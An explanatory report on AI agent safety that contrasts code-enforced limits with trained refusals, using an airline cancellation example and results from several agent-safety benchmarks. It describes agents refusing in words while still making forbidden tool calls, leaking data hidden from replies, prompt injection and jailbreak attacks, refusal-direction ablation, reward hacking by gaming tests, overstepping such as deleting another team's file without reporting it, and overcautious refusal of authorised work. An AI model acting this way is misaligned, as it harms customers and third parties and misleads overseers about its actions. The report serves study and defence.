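# Enforced limits and learned safety in AI agents, and who is liable for what agents do

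## What is an AI agent, and what can limit what it does?

An AI agent is a language model that can act on other systems as well as write text. Software around the model gives it tools, such as a database search, a mailbox or a command line, and carries out the model's requests to use them. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, defines an agent in *Agent Safety is a Box* as something that "runs models and tools in a loop to achieve a goal". He adds that running the model does nothing by itself, and that the tools issue refunds, delete files and send emails. Businesses now use agents to answer customers, write software, reconcile ledgers and sort through overnight alerts.

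The companies that train these models also train them to refuse harmful requests and act carefully. Can anyone rely on that learned behaviour when nothing outside the model restricts its tools? When an agent causes damage, how does the law divide the loss between the company that trained the model and the businesses or people who gave the agent access?

### One cancellation, step by step

The fictional airline in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a convenient example, partly because several later experiments reuse it. It has 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and the agent has thirteen tools, including `cancel_reservation`. Any customer may cancel within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline cancelled the flight. Otherwise, customers may cancel business tickets, but they may cancel economy tickets only if they bought insurance and have a health or weather reason.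 Once the customer has flown any part of the trip, the agent must hand over to a human. Before any cancellation, the agent must collect the reason, list the details and get an explicit yes.

Rules like these interact in odd ways. For example, *GRADUS* (2026) points out that a customer who cannot cancel her economy ticket may pay to upgrade it to business class and then cancel it.

Suppose a customer bought an uninsured economy ticket last week, has changed her plans, and asks the airline's agent to cancel. The correct answer is no. Her request travels like this:

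1. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, sends the model her message together with a description of each tool and a system prompt. The system prompt holds standing instructions, in this case the airline's whole policy.
2. The model replies with a tool call: a structured request containing a tool name, `get_reservation_details`, and an argument, her reservation number. The harness looks up the record and adds it to the conversation.
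3. The model now either declines in words or produces a second tool call, `cancel_reservation`, with the same number. The database has not changed yet.
4. If the model made the call, the harness passes it to the booking system, using credentials that the system accepts. The booking system marks the reservation as cancelled and returns the updated record.
5. The harness gives that record to the model, which tells the customer that her trip is cancelled. The loop ends when a reply contains no further tool call.

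Anthropic's customer documentation for its Claude models, *How tool use works*, describes the same cycle. The model receives a tool's description and results but not its code, so it cannot directly verify whether `cancel_reservation` will check the policy first or just cancel as requested.

In this benchmark, the cancellation tool carries out the agent's request without checking whether the policy allows it. The policy text says that "The API does not check these for the agent", the API being the interface through which the agent reaches the booking system. *GRADUS* lists what goes unchecked: whether the customer has already flown part of the trip, whether any ground for cancellation exists, what the reason is, and whether the customer confirmed. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes how such a tool can work: it confirms that the reservation exists and then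 sets its status to cancelled. A forbidden cancellation therefore produces no error message, and anyone reading the transcript sees a polite agent and a satisfied customer. In the online shop from the same family of benchmarks, by contrast, the cancellation tool checks that the order is still pending and returns an error if it is not.

A lost fare is a small harm. A payment to the wrong account or a deleted production database would follow the same path.

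### Where the cancellation could stop

Training comes first, long before the customer writes. A well-trained model reads the policy, compares it with the record and declines.

The next place to set limits is the system prompt, and instructions there can change what a model does. When Yao and colleagues deleted the policy from the prompt, the success rate of GPT-4o, the best model they tested in 2024, fell from 33 to 11 per cent on the airline tasks. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions from its chat application's prompt than with no system prompt. But a model may not follow its prompt. In a harmless example from Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, the model still deliberated at medium effort or above when told to answer directly without deliberating. Other text can also compete with the prompt, including text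 that an outsider has planted in a document the agent reads, which is known as prompt injection. In *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from the network company Cloudflare, Matt Silverlock argues that a limit is not a boundary if someone can talk their way past it.

Before an action requested by the model is carried out, a person or a second model, called a guard model, can approve or reject it. In one mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, classifiers handle approvals that the user would otherwise give by hand. UK AISI's *Tool Approval*, the documentation for a testing tool from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes review by humans, models or custom rules, and says one reviewer can escalate to another. Developers have to add such review because it isn't part of the model. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, warns students that an agent system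 they build will show no permission prompt unless they write one.

A gate is a fixed rule in the harness's code. It checks the proposed call against the current booking record, then either lets the call through or rejects it and sends the model a reason. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) turns the airline's policy into such rules. One denies `cancel_reservation` unless the ticket is business class, the airline cancelled the flight, the booking is less than 24 hours old, or insurance covers the reason. Another blocks the call if the customer has already flown any of the flights.

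Limits can also be enforced at two points beyond the gate. The first is the credentials in the harness. If they permit only reading, the booking system will reject the cancellation whatever the model wrote. Silverlock would issue a new credential for each task, make it expire when the task ends, and tie it to a key that the harness holds and the model never receives. The second is the booking system, which could apply the airline's rules itself, as the online shop's system does.

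Training and the system prompt depend on the judgement of the model that proposes the call. A guard model depends on another model's judgement, and human approval depends on a person's. From here on, "enforced limit" means a gate, a credential or a check in the receiving system, none of which depends on a model's judgement. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) makes a similar distinction between showing a model the state of its task, telling it what that state implies, and blocking the wrong action. Only blocking works without the model's obedience, and how well it works depends on the accuracy of the recorded state and the quality of the rule applied to it.

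Enforced limits are useful in practice because people can use them in calculations. If code outside the agent allows only one refund per order, for no more than the purchase price, as in Brooker's example, a business can work out its largest possible loss on refunds without knowing anything about the model.

Judgement and rules are not completely separate, though. `cancel_reservation` takes only a reservation number, and an insured customer's reason for cancelling exists only in the conversation. A gate that needs the reason has to get it from something that can interpret conversation, usually a model.

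### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to continue text, and at that stage it has no particular habit of refusing anything. Developers add the habit afterwards, usually by combining several methods. In training with human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, a separate model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and the main model is trained further to produce replies that the separate model scores highly. Developers can also write or generate transcripts of good conduct and train the model to imitate them. They can also write a document describing how the model should behave and why, then use it to improve the transcripts or train the model on texts that discuss it.

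The choice of training data strongly affects how a model behaves. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declined similar opportunities to misbehave reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned openly about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice, worked at least as well. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models given identical fine-tuning could end up with different values because they had earlier been trained on different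 documents about their principles. Developers therefore have to test a model to find out what it learned from its training.

Training gives a language model a tendency to refuse forbidden requests. The model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and software usually chooses among them partly by chance. Training makes "I can't cancel this ticket" much more likely and the forbidden tool call much less likely, but it doesn't add code that blocks the call. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small and by now old model, on 876 harmful prompts. Each prompt was run under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, the setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of words. The model refused 83 per cent of the time overall, but for 32 per cent of the prompts its decision changed at least once across the 20 runs. Those figures can't be assumed to hold for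 newer and larger models, but developers still report their models' refusals as rates.

Even a low failure rate can make errors likely in a busy system. If an agent wrongly cancels one in a thousand of the bookings it should leave alone, the chance of at least one wrong cancellation over *n* such requests is 1 − (1 − 0.001)<sup>*n*</sup>, or 63 per cent when *n* is 1,000. This calculation assumes that failures are independent, which they probably aren't. They tend to cluster around particular wordings, so most customers face a lower risk, but someone who deliberately looks for those wordings could cause failures much more often.

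### Who controls what

Five parties can be involved in the cancelled booking. In the table, the third party is a companion travelling on the same reservation who never spoke to the agent.

| Party | Who that is here | What they control | What they can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trained the model | Training, and any filters it runs on its own servers | Its own test results and the traffic that reaches its servers, but not the code behind the airline's tools |
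| Product builder | A firm that sells the airline a customer-service agent | The harness, including gates and approval steps | Tool calls and their results, as far as the airline shares them |
| Deployer | The airline | The policy text, the choice of tools, the credentials and the booking system | Its own records and the agent's logs, but not the training |
| User | The customer | Her own request | The conversation |
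| Third party | Her companion | Nothing | Nothing, until the seat is gone |

One company often fills several of these rows. Anthropic trains Claude, builds Claude Code, and runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers. Users can also do more than their row lists. Someone who connects a personal assistant to her mailbox has handed over credentials, as the airline did.

Two parties can also share control over a single setting. According to Docker's *Permissions*, the author of an agent in Docker's agent software can configure it to run every tool call without asking, but the person who runs the agent can override that default. If either of them blocks a tool, the other cannot allow it. Docker warns against treating these permissions as a security boundary for untrusted agents and recommends a sandbox, an isolated environment, instead.

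The "can see" column matters because a business that tests only the finished product may not be able to tell whether the model has learned to refuse or a filter is blocking requests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the biosecurity group's tests of OpenAI's model. With the outside classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests on a test about evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, which would have hidden the early variant's weakness from such a business. Safeguards can also distinguish one product from another. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, and Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

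A developer's fix may not reach every deployer. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse at handling some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely addressed this by changing the system prompt of its own chat application while it worked on the training. A business that accesses the models directly and writes its own system prompt does not automatically get that change.

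Anyone who can set a limit on an agent may be blamed when that limit is missing. If the agent cancels the uninsured economy ticket, the airline could have put the rule in its booking system, the product builder could have included a gate, and the developer could have trained the model better or been clearer about how often it fails. The airline will answer that it bought a model whose training it could not inspect, and the developer will answer that it never saw the booking system. The strength of either answer depends heavily on how often trained models make the forbidden call. Leaving out the gate would be defensible if they almost never did, but it is much harder to defend if they do so regularly and the people who left it out had reason to know.

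## Does a model that refuses in words also hold back its actions?

Safety testing of language models began with chat, where a tester asks for something harmful, reads the reply and counts the refusals. For the airline's agent, that count can miss a cancellation, which is what the customer cares about. In a single run, the agent can write "I can't cancel this ticket" and also call `cancel_reservation`, and an ordinary test harness doesn't compare the two.

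In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) trace the worry to earlier work. In 2024, Priyanshu Kumar and colleagues found that a browser agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks after people reworded them, although the model refused the same requests in chat. The same year, Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues released AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives agents harmful multi-step tasks and benign versions that differ only in intent. It scores whether the model refused and how much of the harmful task it completed. They found models "surprisingly compliant", and noticed that models sometimes refused only after several tools had run. But they reported the two scores separately, so readers can't tell how often a model refused and still completed the harmful task in the same run.

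### Counting refusals that come with a forbidden call

Cartagena and Teixeira tested whether models that refuse in words also hold back their actions. They put six models that were current in February 2026 into six invented workplaces: a drug-safety team, a wealth manager, a school, a personnel department, a law firm and a cloud-computing team. Each workplace had four or five simulated tools and records containing planted personal details. Each model received seven improper requests per workplace. Five used a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get a model to comply with something it would otherwise refuse, such as an invented emergency or a false claim to be a senior official. The other two were direct requests with no jailbreak. Two legitimate requests per workplace served as controls.

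The experimenters ran every request under three system prompts. The neutral prompt told the model to use its tools to help. The safety prompt added instructions to check that each call was authorised and to explain why it couldn't comply if a request seemed to break privacy rules. The tool-encouraging prompt told it to "proactively" call the relevant tools first. The experimenters also varied whether the request named a tool, and whether a gate blocked calls, silently recorded them or was absent. They ran each combination three times. After removing errors, they had 17,420 runs, which cost about $120 in fees.

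The GAP benchmark's main measure is whether the model attempted any forbidden tool call during the run. Fixed rules in code decide this, without a second model's judgment. The measure that gives the benchmark its name counts runs in which the model attempted a forbidden call but refused in its final reply and revealed none of the planted details there. A low GAP rate doesn't by itself show that a model is safe, because a model that never refuses would score zero.

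The first three columns of figures below give the percentage of improper requests on which the model attempted no forbidden call. The last two columns cover only the neutral prompt.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety prompt | Tool-encouraging prompt | Runs with no tool call at all | No forbidden call, among runs with at least one call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 | 74 | 24 |
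| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 | 22 | 11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 | 21 | 15 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 | 7 | 14 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 | 19 | 14 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 | 14 | 11 |

Under the neutral prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80 per cent of runs, and the other five models did so in 21 to 33 per cent. Adding a few sentences of safety wording raised the rate for all six models and more than doubled it for GPT-5.2.

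The most quoted result comes from the tool-encouraging prompt. GPT-5.2 refused in its final reply in 266 runs, and in 211 of those (79.3 per cent) it had already attempted a forbidden call. The rate was 7.2 per cent for Claude and between 34 and 53 per cent for the other four models. Under the safety prompt, the rates fell to between 1 per cent (Claude) and 31 per cent (DeepSeek), but there were still 219 runs across the six models in which the model refused in its final reply after attempting a forbidden call.

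The 79.3 per cent figure for GPT-5.2 is a share of its refusals, and under that prompt it refused in only about a third of its runs. It refused in words and still attempted the forbidden call in 28 per cent of all runs. In another 56 per cent, it attempted the call without a clean refusal. Plain compliance was therefore the larger problem, although a business reading the transcripts would spot it more easily than the contradiction.

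Cartagena and Teixeira scored the last reply, after all the tool calls had finished, so some of these runs may show a model that looked something up, realised what it was and declined to pass it on. The airline's agent is supposed to do something similar, since it has to look up a reservation before it can refuse a request. In most of the invented workplaces, however, any call to a tool that reads sensitive data counted as forbidden, because the model could already see from the tool's description what it held. Cartagena and Teixeira also argue that in a real system the query reaches the database the moment it runs. That seems a good reason to count the call as a violation for patient records, where reading them may itself be a breach, but it would be a weak one if the lookup were harmless.

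Some individual runs are hard to explain as innocent exploration. GPT-5.2 sometimes replaced a person's details with "[REDACTED]" in its reply but included the real ones in its tool call. In one run, Claude identified a jailbreak, resolved not to help bypass security, and then tried to read four production credentials, reasoning that it would "let the access controls handle" the question of permission. A gate blocked the attempt, but without it the simulated tools would have returned the credentials. A rough keyword sort put 222 of Claude's 254 failures in the same class, where the model acknowledges the risk and acts anyway. This pattern should worry anyone who connects a model to tools that don't check permissions, because the model may be assuming that someone else has installed a limit.

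### How much of the safety was staying away from tools

Under the neutral prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80 per cent of runs, mostly because it called no tools at all in 74 per cent of them. In the remaining 26 per cent, it avoided forbidden calls about a quarter of the time, and 74 + (26 × 0.24) gives the overall figure of 80. DeepSeek almost always called a tool, so inaction added little to its figure. Among runs with at least one call, the six models avoided forbidden calls 11 to 24 per cent of the time.

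The safety wording also worked largely by reducing tool calls altogether. It raised the share of GPT-5.2's runs with no tool calls from 22 to 67 per cent, but among the runs that did include a call, the share with no forbidden calls rose only from 11 to 15 per cent. Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain why DeepSeek used fewer tools, and so looked safer, when the prompt urged it to use more.

Claude's 80 per cent is not entirely misleading, because making no call is the correct response when a request is improper and the useful tools all lead to forbidden data. Looking only at runs with a call excludes the cases in which a model declined properly, so the range of 11 to 24 per cent is too low for all six models, though 80 per cent may be too high for Claude. To settle the question, we would need to know whether the same model uses its tools readily when the work is allowed. The published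 results for the legitimate requests don't show this, because they count forbidden calls and not finished work.

### The same request with and without tools

The GAP benchmark compares a model's words with its tool calls within one run. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared separate runs of matching requests. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in sets of three versions: ordinary chat without tools, with tools, and with tools plus jailbreak-style pressure. They then counted how often harmful requests that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call in the version with tools.

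With tools and no added pressure, the share of harmful requests that a model refused in chat but then answered with an unsafe call ranged from 10 per cent for Command R 7B to 52 per cent for Qwen3-14B. Qwen refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat, then made an unsafe call on about 150 of those 289. The jailbreak-style version raised Qwen's figure to 66 per cent but changed the others much less. A larger model was not reliably safer, as Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), had a rate of 23 per cent. Command R's rate was low because it rarely used tools. It called a tool on only 11 per cent of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It was also reluctant to use tools on harmless requests.

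The matching is imperfect because the versions with tools told the model which tool to use, while the chat versions mentioned none, so the wording changed along with the tools. Gupta and colleagues accept that they cannot separate the two effects. Cartagena and Teixeira provide some evidence about the effect of wording, because they wrote every request twice, once naming the tool and once describing only the goal. The difference was statistically significant for only one of their six models, GPT-5.2, at 10 percentage points. Naming the tool therefore probably explains some of the divergence in the matched study, but is unlikely to explain most of it. That study's five models are also small or old by late-2026 standards, and the experimenters recorded each proposed tool call without carrying it out.

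### Looking for the refusal inside the model

Cartagena and Teixeira suspect that refusals in words fail to carry over to actions because writing a reply and choosing a tool call are partly separate processes inside a model, and safety training has mostly shaped the writing. They could not check this because they tested the models only from outside. Gupta and colleagues used models whose inner workings they could inspect.

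As a model reads a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Researchers average those lists over many harmful requests and over many harmless ones, then subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, like north-east on a map but with thousands of coordinates instead of two. The reading for any new request is a single number, how far the request's list lies along that direction. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that deleting this direction suppressed refusals in chat models and that adding it made them refuse too much, so researchers call it the refusal direction.

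Gupta and colleagues took the reading just before the model started its answer. The reading fell when tools were present in four of the five models, all except Llama. Runs with unsafe tool calls also tended to have lower readings. When one run with an unsafe call was compared with one without, the unsafe run had the lower reading 76 to 86 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

Tools weaken the signal, but this seems to explain only part of why refusals fail. The researchers reset the signal to its value in the matching chat request and let the model continue. This removed only 13 per cent of the unsafe calls in Llama, 20 per cent in Mistral, 24 per cent in Qwen and 34 per cent in Command R. It removed 90 per cent in Gemma, but Gemma had made few unsafe calls to begin with.

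When a call disappeared, the model had usually stopped using the tool rather than made a safer call. Of the calls the models still made, 80 to 96 per cent were unsafe. Turning the signal up further could remove nearly all the unsafe calls in Mistral and Llama, but it would also remove 87 to 90 per cent of the harmless ones.

The reading therefore has more to do with whether the model acts at all than with which action it picks. This fits the GAP results, where safety wording mainly produced runs without tool calls. There is some reason to doubt the label "refusal direction", though, because deleting that direction in Qwen and Gemma made them refuse harmful chat requests more often, when the name implies they would refuse less. The experiment also doesn't rule out that a signal spread over several directions or layers would govern the choice of action better.

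### Does refusal training reach the tool call?

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) found the same contradiction in a simpler setting. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, they gave seven small open models one tool, which fetches a web page, and 296 harmful requests that each included the address of a relevant page. None of the requests used a jailbreak. When the models called the tool, they also refused in writing 33.6 per cent of the time. The rate ranged from zero in Mistral-7B to 47 per cent in Mistral-Nemo.

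This design controls for tool avoidance better than the others. When the researchers asked for a harmless summary of the same page, the models called the tool 95 to 100 per cent of the time, so their lower rates on most harmful requests reflect the request rather than a general reluctance to use the tool. For 147 of the requests, the researchers also tested the effects of the action and the topic separately. Replacing the harmful action, such as explaining how to produce something, with a neutral one changed the rate of calls by 19 percentage points on average, while replacing the dangerous topic changed it by 8. The models were therefore responding at least partly to what the user wanted done.

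Fetching a public page harms nobody, so any harm in this experiment comes from the reply. On average, 74.5 per cent of the replies that followed a fetch were harmful. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 8 per cent of harmful requests, but 67 per cent of its replies were harmful, and it wrote nearly all of those from memory. Anyone monitoring only the fetches would have thought it the safest of the seven models.

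Nawal and colleagues then trained each model on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 harmless ones paired with ordinary answers, with no tool calls in the data. Harmful tool calls fell by 20 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B, 55 in Hermes 3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo, and all three still used the tool on at least 95 per cent of harmless requests. The other four models were damaged to some degree, and two of them stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests. This was a pilot with one recipe and one training run per model, but it shows that refusal training on text can sometimes also reduce harmful actions.

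That makes the strongest sceptical position hard to accept as stated. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) calls refusal training for agents a "category error". It argues that a model can learn to recognise harmful text because the text is harmful in itself. An action is harmful when it goes beyond what the user authorised, and the paper argues that a model can't tell this from the text it sees. It concludes that training cannot make an agent's actions safe, and that safety has to come from least privilege (giving a program only the access its present task needs) enforced outside the model.

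The argument is strong when only a person knows whether an action is permitted, or when that information is in a system the model can't read. But missing information doesn't explain the cancelled ticket. The policy is in the system prompt, and the fare, insurance and flight times are in the record, so the model can work out that the cancellation isn't allowed.

Other researchers train on the actions themselves. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, began by running GPT-4o and GPT-5 as plain agents on AgentHarm. Neither refused any harmful tasks, although GPT-5 completed little of the harm, scoring 0.11 compared with 0.31 for GPT-4o. The researchers then gave both models a prompt suggesting a safety check before each action, and a tool used only to refuse. Calling that tool ends the run, so a model can't refuse and then carry on. Refusals of harmful tasks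 rose to above 90 per cent, but refusals of harmless tasks also rose, from zero to 19 per cent for GPT-4o and 24 per cent for GPT-5.

They also trained the behaviour into four open models. The model attempts a task four times, a judge model compares the attempts in pairs and picks the safer and more appropriate one in each pair, and training reinforces what the winning attempts did. Because the judge sees every intermediate call, an attempt can lose because of its actions even if its final message is faultless.

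On tests that the models hadn't trained on, the size of each model's gains depended on where it started. Qwen2.5-7B's harm score fell from 0.18 to 0.09. Qwen3-4B nearly doubled the share of harmless tasks it finished on one test. Phi-4, which had been too cautious, became more useful and somewhat less safe. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes several related methods. One turns an agent's failures into examples of how to repair them. Another trains agents to carry out harmless requests, refuse malicious ones and ask the user before taking sensitive actions.

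### Newer models hold back more, including when they shouldn't

Developers have started to test actions as well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes evaluations, built from difficult real conversations, that score "the actions taken by the model, not just the final response". OpenAI reports that Astra recognises harmful agentic requests better than its predecessors and avoids harmful actions more often. Anthropic reports that in cybersecurity tests of Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more legitimate ones.

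*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) measures that trade-off with 1,000 families of tasks, each with four versions that share the same tools and workflow. Two of these versions are most relevant here. One is a task that looks routine but that nobody authorised, and the other is a task that looks risky but is fully authorised. An agent that simply avoids anything that looks risky will fail the second kind, which the GAP benchmark did not check.

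GPT-5.5 behaved safely on 99.5 per cent of the tasks that looked routine but were unauthorised, and completed only 28.7 per cent of those that looked risky but were authorised. The corresponding rates were 99.9 and 40.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, 99.5 and 58.7 per cent for Kimi K3, and 83.6 and 55.9 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These models are older than GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the tools were simulated, and automatic judges scored the results, though their scores were close to those of human reviewers.

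The contrast with February's results is still large, although the figures can't be compared directly because the two benchmarks use different tasks and Yang and colleagues did not count written refusals that accompany forbidden calls. In the best models, learned safety behaviour now extends to tool calls at least some of the time. One comparison in the same study points to training as a cause. Qwen3.8-27B was safe on 97.4 per cent of the unauthorised tasks, and a version labelled "Uncensored" on 66.4 per cent. The uncensored version also completed 90.2 per cent of the permitted tasks that looked risky, against 37.1 per cent for the original. If the label has its usual meaning, that a model's refusals have been removed, those refusals were preventing many unauthorised actions as well as authorised ones.

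For the airline, a model like GPT-5.5 might wrongly cancel very few tickets but also turn away customers who are entitled to refunds. A business that finds this unacceptable will look for ways to make its agent less cautious, such as changing the harness, the software that runs the model as an agent. Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw, a harness that pushes the model to keep using tools until the job is done. Its completion of risky-looking authorised tasks rose by about 8 points, with no loss of safety on unauthorised ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro became more cautious in its own harness. Its safety rose from 83.6 to 94.3 per cent, but its completion of authorised work fell from 55.9 to 45.6 per cent. A developer's test of the model without a harness can therefore be off by about ten points, in either direction, for the agent that customers use.

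## How often does learned safety behaviour fail under attack or on long tasks?

Most of the tests described so far gave an agent a single improper request. Deployed agents also read emails and web pages from strangers, pursue a goal through dozens of tool calls, and submit their results to automatic checks. Each of these can cause a different kind of failure, and a model that avoids one kind may still be prone to another.

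Prompt injection is an attack by an outsider. Suppose an insured customer sends the airline a scanned doctor's letter, and someone else has hidden a request in the scan to send the refund to a different account. If the model treats that request as an instruction, the attacker gets the money, although the customer did nothing wrong.

An agent can also overstep when nobody is attacking it. Suppose two friends share a reservation and one asks to drop out. The `cancel_reservation` tool takes only a reservation number, so the agent may cancel the whole booking to meet her request, and her friend would lose his seat.

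Cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, means passing the check on a task without doing the task. If the airline asks a programming agent to repair its fare calculator until every test passes, the agent can write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers, but customers would still get the wrong fares.

### Prompt injection

Developers publish injection rates in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests. The figures below come from those cards or from developers' announcements. The technology news site VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and covered the browser tests of a later Anthropic model. The agency Digital Applied (2026) took the Claude Fable 5 figure from that model's card. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reported OpenAI's result as the share of attacks resisted, which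 is converted in the table to the share that worked.

| Model | Setting | What the figure counts | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Constrained coding environment | 200 attempts | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | A single attempt | 17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | At least one success by the 200th attempt | 78.6 |
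| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | At least one success by the 200th attempt | 57.1 |
| Anthropic model, mid-2026 | 129 browser environments, before safeguards | Each attempt | 31.5 |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | Probably each attempt | 0.41 |
| GPT-6 Sol, October 2026 | Instructions planted in outside content | Probably each attempt | 2.87 |

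The four rows for Opus 4.6 show how much the rate can change for the same model. They also show that attempts are not independent. If each attempt had a separate 17.8 per cent chance of success, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 79 per cent, and 200 would have made success practically certain. But about a fifth of the cases withstood all 200 attempts, so some cases must have been much easier to attack than others.

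Attacks on Fable 5 succeeded in 0.41 per cent of attempts, a clear improvement on the 2.09 per cent that Digital Applied gives for Claude Opus 4.8. The attacker in that test was adaptive, changing its approach in response to what the model did. With 200 attempts per scenario, a rate of 0.41 per cent gives an average of 0.8 successes per scenario. That average could come from a few very weak scenarios or from one lucky success in most of them. A business would want to know which, because it could avoid the weak scenarios if there were only a few.

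OpenAI reports separate figures for direct attacks, where the hostile instruction comes from the person talking to the model, and indirect attacks, where it is in material the model reads. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 per cent of direct attacks and 97.13 per cent of indirect ones. Indirect attacks matter more for an agent that reads email all day, and if these figures are shares of attempts, about one in 35 indirect attacks succeeded.

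These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the developers. VentureBeat makes this point about the 31.5 per cent figure and a published robustness score of 0.963. The score came from known attacks in one setting, while the browser tests used an attacker that adapted in real time. Google described Gemini 3 as more resistant to injection but gave no number at its launch. Outside testers have since published some results. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models. Attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded 94.3 per cent of the time, apparently when the attacker had 15 attempts. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result up to then on a Gray Swan injection benchmark.

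Determined attackers generally do better than fixed test sets suggest, because they can keep changing their approach and need to succeed only once. Success also depends on skill. In November 2026 Gray Swan held a public contest in breaking models' safeguards, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 4,508 participants and 5.7 million attempts. Of those attempts, 2.8 per cent succeeded, ranging from 0.3 per cent against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent against Nemotron. Only 1,179 participants succeeded at all, averaging 133 successes each, so the average rate overstates the danger from casual attackers and understates the danger from skilled ones.

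### Overstepping

Overstepping is harder to measure, because the harm depends on what the user would have wanted. In the AgentBoundary tests, the best models did not go ahead with more than 99 per cent of the tasks that looked routine but nobody had authorised. Those tests had a clear answer about what was allowed, which everyday instructions often lack.

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a public collection by Reward Hacking in the Wild, holds 3,607 reports of agents misbehaving in everyday use, gathered from software forums and other public posts. A language model sorted the reports into categories that can overlap, labelling 43 per cent as overeagerness, 17 per cent as destructive actions and 6 per cent as reward hacking. It rated about four-fifths of them as negligible or minor, and 121 as severe.

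Nobody has verified these reports, and the collection doesn't count the tasks that went well, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate. It probably also exaggerates how much more common overstepping is than cheating, since users notice a deleted folder sooner than code that passes a test by cheating. Still, it suggests that a business is more likely to hear about an agent that did too much than about one that cheated. Overstepping also happens in formal tests. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, August 2026) reported that agents had taken unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation.

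### Cheating

Gray Swan publishes the broadest current comparison of cheating rates, a benchmark covering 20 models and 25 scenarios. Its main figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

| Model | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
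| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

The small differences in this table don't mean much. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, which stretches almost from GPT-6.2 Sol's score to Gemini 4 Neon's. But the gap between the top and bottom scores is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

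Gray Swan's definition of cheating also covers some overstepping. It includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared software cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Most people would call that overstepping, so the tracker's figures are best read as a combined rate for misbehaviour without an attacker.

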